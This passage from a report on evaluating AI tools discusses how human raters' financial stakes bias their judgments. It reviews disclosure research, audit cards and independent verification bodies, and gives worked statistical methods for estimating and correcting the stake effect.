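Disclosure can work only if readers adjust for what they learn. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested letters that told patients about their doctors' ties to industry. This field experiment found that the letters informed patients, but concluded that disclosure was not a complete solution if patients were expected to allow for bias in their decisions. Experts may also fail to adjust. Carnegie Mellon University's *Study* (2019) reports that researchers found disclosed conflicts had no effect on the recommendations of a journal's peer reviewers, or on their ratings of a paper's methods, conclusions and objectivity.

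Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Reported trust fell by 28% on average. The size of a payment made little difference, since a $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Control over the results mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it had waived that right. If readers of AI evaluations react in the same way, a developer could gain credibility by giving up any right to review the results.

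Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an identical independent one. Trust falls by only 28% when readers learn of a conflict, because they already suspect that some papers are conflicted. Suppose an independent paper is worth 100 to a reader and a conflicted one is worth 61. Suppose also that 39% of papers are conflicted, which is the share with potential conflicts in one leading economics journal. A reader who doesn't know whether a paper is conflicted should value it at about 85. Learning of a conflict lowers that to 61, a fall of 28%.

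An evaluator shouldn't simply take 39% off the ratings of experts with a stake. The figure measures the bias readers suspect, which may differ from the actual bias, and if a stake pushes ratings down, the correction should raise them. Experts may also be too forgiving of people like themselves. Economists who study competition between companies reduced their trust less than financial economists did when the conflicted author was an expert witness in a competition case. Financial economists reduced theirs less when the author was a financial consultant.

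The medical studies that Barrios and colleagues reviewed suggest that strict methods limit bias. Among observational studies, in which researchers do not control who gets a treatment, the odds of a significant result were 22 times higher when industry sponsored the study. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, though sponsored and independent studies may also have tested different products.

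### Panels with opposed stakes

An evaluator who can't find neutral experts could recruit people with opposing interests. To judge an AI that reads mammograms, a hospital could ask both managers whose budgets would benefit and radiologists who might lose work. The company valuation experiment offers some support for this approach. The sellers' and buyers' agents were each off by about $4 million, but in opposite directions. The midpoint of their private valuations was therefore $13.7 million, close to the professors' figure of $14 million.

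The midpoint was accurate because the two biases were almost equal, but biases from real stakes may not be. Suppose the AI deserves 3.5 out of 5, the managers overrate it by 0.3 and the radiologists underrate it by 0.9. Their ratings of 3.8 and 2.6 average 3.2, which is too low. The evaluator would do better to report both groups' ratings. If each group is biased in the expected direction, the right answer lies between them, and readers can see how much the verdict depends on whom the hospital asks.

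Managers and radiologists also differ in what they know about scans. A better panel would consist only of radiologists, some from practices that would keep the savings and some whose jobs are at risk. They could agree on the criteria before seeing any results. Each could also write down the weaknesses in their own position, which nearly closed the gap between the two sides in the motorcycle experiment. This design takes more time and twice as many recruits, and if the two sides discuss their scores, they may negotiate a compromise instead of judging the AI.

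### Audit cards

A buyer who reads an evaluation often can't tell whether its organisers took any of these precautions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each evaluation of an AI model come with a standard summary of who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the organisers selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The summary would also give reasons for the main choices and list the assumptions and limitations.

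Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they covered each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.15 for the evaluators' selection and pay, the lowest score. Three of the 20 gave any details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details tended to concern people hired to provide a human comparison, not the main evaluation team. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, and three described their background.

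A useful card for an expert-rater pipeline would also state how many raters use the developer's products at work, how many own its shares, what raters earned per task and whether the developer could remove findings. Evolv's public report on its weapons scanner would have looked very different if it had disclosed whether Evolv could remove findings.

An audit card takes time to prepare, which may be hard for small evaluators, and outsiders would struggle to verify it. The scoring also rewards only openness, so evaluators who disclose that they had no review process, and explain why, get full marks for that item. Audit cards are also a form of disclosure, so they depend on readers knowing how to adjust for what they learn.

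### Independent verification bodies

Independent verification organisations would go further by changing who chooses and pays the evaluators. These licensed groups of experts would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets such organisations apply for official recognition but doesn't require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028.

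AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose a system much like the one in Gujarat. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately run administrator would assign evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work. A company could challenge an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick its own. An oversight body would check a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints.

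Evaluators in this system would earn no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since paying them per fault would give them a stake in an unfavourable one. They could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, or evaluate any company in which they or their close family owned shares.

The Gujarat results make this plan more credible, but they come from an existing system with compulsory audits, numerical limits and a regulator that often punished violations. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions they describe do not exist yet, and that many evaluation methods still need validating. They also have no tested way to deal with evaluators' political or ideological conflicts. Some of them work for organisations such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could benefit from more funding for independent evaluation.

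### Estimating the stake effect

An evaluator who can't remove a rater's stake may still be able to measure its effect on the ratings. Suppose some doctors work at clinics that would save money with an AI scribe, and others work at clinics that would not. Each doctor rates two sets of the scribe's notes from 1 to 7, one labeled as written by AI and the other unlabeled. The evaluator randomly chooses which notes get the label. The numbers below are invented.

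| Raters | Labelled notes | Blinded notes | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stake | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Without a stake | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The label adds 0.2 points even among doctors with nothing to gain, perhaps because they like AI in general. Subtracting this from the 0.7 leaves the part that goes with the stake:

**stake effect = (5.6 − 4.9) − (5.0 − 4.8) = 0.5 points**

Comparing only the two groups' labelled ratings would have given 0.6. The extra 0.1 also appears when the notes are blinded, so it probably reflects a difference in leniency or taste between the groups.

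The evaluator needs enough raters to distinguish 0.5 points from chance. The label will affect some doctors more than others, and suppose these individual effects have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters in each group is:

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 91**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The study would need 182 doctors in all, 91 per group, and detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many. Even with 91 per group, an estimate of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.85, so an evaluator who subtracts 0.5 from every rating by a doctor with a stake should also report that uncertainty.

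The estimate also depends on doctors not recognising the scribe's style in the blinded notes. If they do, their stake can raise those ratings too, and 0.5 will be too low. Having everyone rate the blinded notes first would help, because they could otherwise learn the AI's style from the labelled ones. Any effect of the order should be similar in both groups and cancel out.

Selection is a more serious problem. Clinics that would save money may employ doctors who are keener on AI for other reasons, and the evaluator would then wrongly attribute that enthusiasm to the stake. The evaluator could avoid this by assigning the stake at random, as in the mammogram experiment suggested earlier.

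### Separating a stake from leniency

Many evaluators have a large set of existing ratings and no budget for a new experiment. They can use regression to estimate several influences on the ratings at once, with a version of the rating model from the start of this report:

**rating = quality of the work + rater's leniency + β × stake + noise**

The regression gives each piece of work a quality and each rater a leniency, then finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The stake variable is 1 if the rater gains from a good verdict on the tool and 0 otherwise, and β is the number of points that having a stake adds to a rating.

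This works if raters have a stake in some of the tools they judge but not in others. Suppose Dr Adams works at a clinic that would save money with scribe X but has no plans to use scribe Y. Dr Brown has no stake in either.

| | Scribe X | Scribe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Dr Brown | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Adams rates scribe Y 0.4 points higher than Brown does, and since neither has a stake in Y, that gap reflects Adams's greater leniency. On scribe X the gap is 0.9 points, so the stake accounts for the other 0.5. With only two doctors this could easily be noise, but a regression makes the same kind of comparison across hundreds of raters.

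If Adams had a stake in both scribes, the comparison would fail, because the evaluator couldn't tell whether Adams rated both highly because of the stake or because Adams is a lenient rater. The evaluator could instead compare the average ratings of doctors with a stake to those of doctors without one, but would have to assume that the two groups are equally lenient.

The result can also mislead in the first case. Adams's clinic may have chosen scribe X because its doctors had tried it and thought it was better, so some of the 0.5 would be honest opinion. Or Adams may have given scribe Y a lower score because it competes with X. That would make Adams look less lenient than they are and the stake effect look too large.

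### When every expert has the same stake

A regression can't estimate the effect of experts' stake on their ratings if all the qualified experts have the same stake. Suppose an AI threatens the income of every radiologist who could judge it, and they give it an average rating of 4.0. The ratings would be the same whether the AI deserves a 4.0 and the stake has no effect, or it deserves a 4.5 and the stake lowers every rating by 0.5. Statistical software will usually drop the stake from the equation or report an error.

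The evaluator then needs ratings from people outside the panel whose stakes differ, such as recently retired radiologists. Radiologists in a country with a severe shortage of them may have little to fear from an AI that reads scans, although they may be used to different patients and equipment.

When experts' stakes differ in size, researchers can also estimate how someone with no stake would rate the system. If radiologists who would lose 10% of their income rate the AI at 4.3 and those who would lose 30% rate it at 3.9, a straight line through the two points gives 4.5 for someone who would lose nothing. This assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and that ratings fall at a constant rate as the loss grows, even below 10%, where nobody was asked.

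If none of these comparisons is possible, the evaluator can use data instead of opinions for questions that have a factual answer. For example, the evaluator can use cancer registries to count the cancers that the AI and the radiologists each missed, as research on computer-aided detection has done.
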